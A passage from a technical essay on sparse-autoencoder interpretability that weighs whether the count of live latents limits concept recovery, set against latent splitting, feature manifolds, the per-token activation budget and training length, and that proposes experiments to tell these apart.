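In an ablation on activations with 256 coordinates, Vafaii and colleagues changed how BeFOND's latents affect one another. The MCC was 0.28 with no interactions, and also when overlapping latents could only strengthen one another, which made nearly the whole dictionary active. It rose to 0.69 when they could only suppress one another. Almost every latent was live in all three versions, so the live count can't explain the difference. With suppression, a latent responds less to inputs that another latent already accounts for, and training then adjusts its direction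 on more suitable examples.

These results are still compatible with the live count setting an upper limit on recovery. In the full-width comparison, every dictionary with more than 10 per cent of its latents dead scored below 0.6, while those with fewer than 4 per cent dead scored from 0.65 to 0.90. A high live count seems to have been necessary for good recovery but not sufficient. But the benchmark makes this limit easy to reach, because it has exactly one latent per feature. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so we can't calculate the limit there.

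### New latents and finer versions of old ones

Additional live latents can represent something new or divide up what the dictionary already represents. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, separated these two groups in L1 dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. They compared each latent in a dictionary of 1,536 with the most similar decoder direction in a dictionary of 768, and called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was at most 0.7, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

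They then added the latents of the larger dictionary to the smaller one, one at a time. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 lowered the reconstruction error. Of the 879 others, 598 raised it, because the smaller dictionary already represented most of what they contributed, so adding them made the reconstruction overshoot. Adding all the novel latents together reduced the error by almost 10 per cent, about half the difference in error between the two dictionaries.

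Bussmann and Leask also replaced latents in the smaller dictionary with their finer, non-novel counterparts from the larger one. Most of these swaps raised the error slightly but reduced the number of latents active per input. In a comment on the post, they describe a single weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary that becomes separate latents for individual days in a dictionary of 49,152.

About 43 per cent of latents were novel in this pair, although the post's introduction gives about 35 per cent. If revived latents divide in the same way, more than half would refine existing concepts. Counting live latents doesn't separate the two groups. For example, the number of live latents in Skierś and colleagues' diffusion dictionaries kept growing with width, but we can't tell from that how many of the additional latents were novel.

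Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries only from latents that were novel when added. They took these latents from successively wider SAEs and then retrained the decoder. One such dictionary with 40,214 latents had a lower error than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. This would count against the live count as the limit if both had the same number of latents active per input (L0), but the stitched dictionaries have a much higher L0, which lowers the error by itself. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for a slightly wider ordinary SAE. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing novel latents.

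Dorrell's theory explains why finer versions are so common. In an optimal L1 dictionary, no latent fires only on inputs where another is also active. A "labrador" latent beside a "dog" latent would break this rule, because every labrador is a dog. Training can resolve the conflict by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, or by making the "dog" latent stop firing on labradors. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no pair that broke the rule on the training data.

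Finer latents help a researcher who wants to detect Mondays in particular. But a researcher who wants to know which concepts the model represents at all may learn little more from a dictionary with many more live latents.

### Features that can absorb many latents

Some features need more than one number to describe them. For example, a model might place the days of the week around a circle in two dimensions. Such a curved set of values is called a feature manifold. An SAE can cover the circle with a few latents, or with dozens that each fire on a shorter arc.

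Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask when this would use up most of a dictionary. They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ latents, the best allocation minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = n,$$

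where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on inputs that contain the feature. For a feature that is simply present or absent, the first latent removes most of the loss and further ones add nothing. A dictionary for such features should give one latent to each of the $n$ most common.

With a manifold, the loss may keep falling slowly as latents are added. Suppose it falls as $n_i^{-t}$ for every feature, and the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+r)}$. At the best allocation, one more latent is worth the same wherever it goes, so $n_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+t)}$. If $t > r$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width. If $t < r$, it grows only as

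$$n^{(1+t)/(1+r)}.$$

For $r = 0.5$ and $t = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so doubling the dictionary adds only about 62 per cent more features.

Even one manifold can take up most of the latents. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others simple. With $t$ far below $r$, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. Nearly all the remaining latents covered the manifold, and in a real SAE they would count as live. Reviving more latents would lower the error but add few features.

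Experiments by Michaud and colleagues give some reason to doubt that real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on points from the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would for a feature that varies in intensity, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They consider the second case more realistic, but leave the question open.

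Their estimate of $r$ is also doubtful. They sorted the latents of two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, by firing frequency. Frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other, and they inferred an $r$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the power is $-(1+r)$, so $r$ would be negative and the number of features would keep pace with width. The slopes cover only ranks 100 to 10,000, and a latent's frequency may differ from that of the underlying feature, so they don't settle the value of $r$.

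If many latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions should be almost identical. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the dictionary they examined, which had about 262,000 latents, every one of those neighbours was dead across more than 250 million tokens. They suggest that two latents may have become so similar during training that the sparsity penalty eliminated one. Reviving that latent in its old direction would only restore a near-duplicate.

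### Too few active latents per token

The number of latents that can fire on each token, $k$, may limit a dictionary more than the total number of latents. In Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, at 4,194,304 latents and $k = 32$, doubling the number of latents lowers the total error by about 4 per cent, while doubling $k$ lowers it by about 12 per cent. But raising $k$ usually revives dead latents too, so an experiment that changes $k$ may not separate its effect from that of the live count.

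Vafaii and colleagues provide weak evidence that wider dictionaries benefit from a larger $k$. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries of several widths on Gemma-2-2B and tested how well a single latent could detect a given concept. The best target L0 rose from 400 at 16,384 latents to 800 at 524,288. Accuracy rose only from 76.7 to 77.3 per cent, even though the dictionary was 32 times as wide. For Matryoshka dictionaries, the best target was 200 at both widths, so the pattern doesn't hold for every design.

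### Latents that need more training

A latent can be live long before it has finished training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the 500-million-token level after far fewer tokens, but individual latents needed more training to resemble those in the 500-million-token SAEs.

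A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the larger run, with cosine similarities above 0.7. On Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction of a BatchTopK dictionary rose from 2.2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 16.9 per cent at 25 million and 28.9 per cent at 50 million. For an L1 dictionary, it rose from 28.4 per cent at 5 million tokens to 47.3 per cent at 50 million. More data can thus change what the latents represent even after reconstruction has almost stopped improving.

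But agreement with the larger run doesn't prove that a latent is correct. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different latents. Two of their three example matched pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared their starting weights, and some of the agreement could come from those weights. Ghosh and colleagues also report using each activation once while keeping the number of training steps fixed across budgets. These conditions are hard to reconcile, so the smaller budgets may have meant fewer updates as well as less data.

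Rare features make the shortage worse. Vafaii and colleagues show that under ordinary gradient descent, the update to a latent's decoder direction is proportional to how often its feature occurs. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the slowest direction in a dictionary of 16,384 latents takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. In a simplified analysis, Adam reduces that minimum ratio to 128. BeFOND, which rescales the updates to compensate for rarity, reached an MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. Versions that used ordinary gradients for inference or learning scored lower even after 100,000 updates.

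More data doesn't always help, though. At 524,288 latents, the Gemma Scope dictionary they evaluated had been trained on 8 billion tokens, 160 times as many as their BatchTopK dictionaries, yet both detected concepts with about 77 per cent accuracy using a single latent. Rescaling the activations for their own dictionaries may have made up for some of the missing data, but training length was evidently not the main limit on this measure.

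### Telling the limits apart in one SAE

The most direct experiment on a finished SAE with many dead latents is to revive some of them without changing the width. A researcher would continue training two copies on the same new tokens, with the same $k$ and learning rate, but use resampling or AuxK in only one. The untreated copy shows how much of any improvement comes from longer training alone. If its live count stays steady, it also serves as a second experiment. The table gives the expected results under each explanation.

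| What limits the dictionary | Reviving latents at fixed width | Longer training at a steady live count |
|---|---|---|
| Number of live latents | Error falls and new concepts appear | Little change |
| The data need no more latents | Error hardly changes, and revived latents may fall silent again | Little change |
| Splitting, or latents covering a manifold | Error or L0 falls, but few new concepts appear | Little change |
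| Number active per token | Small gain unless $k$ also rises | Little change |
| Amount of training | Small gain at first | Error falls or more concepts appear |

The error should change by only a few per cent even if half the latents were dead, so concept recovery is the more sensitive measure. The researcher could separate new latents from finer versions of old ones by comparing each revived latent with every latent that was already live, using Bussmann and Leask's threshold of 0.7. Switching off the auxiliary loss and training a little longer would show which revived latents keep firing without it.

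Comparing dictionaries with the same number of live latents tests the other half of the claim, that width by itself adds nothing. Wang and colleagues' dictionary of 65,536 latents for the layer 7 attention output had 3,919 live ones. It would be compared with a dictionary of about 4,000 latents, trained on the same tokens with the same $k$ and a remedy that keeps nearly all of its latents alive. The average live latent would then fire equally often in both.

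If the number of live latents is the limit, the two dictionaries should reconstruct the activations about equally well and capture similar numbers of concepts. If the narrow one does better, whatever killed latents in the wide one probably also harmed the ones that stayed live, as the protein dictionaries suggest. If the wide one does better, its extra width may have helped by providing a larger choice of starting directions, even though most of its latents died.
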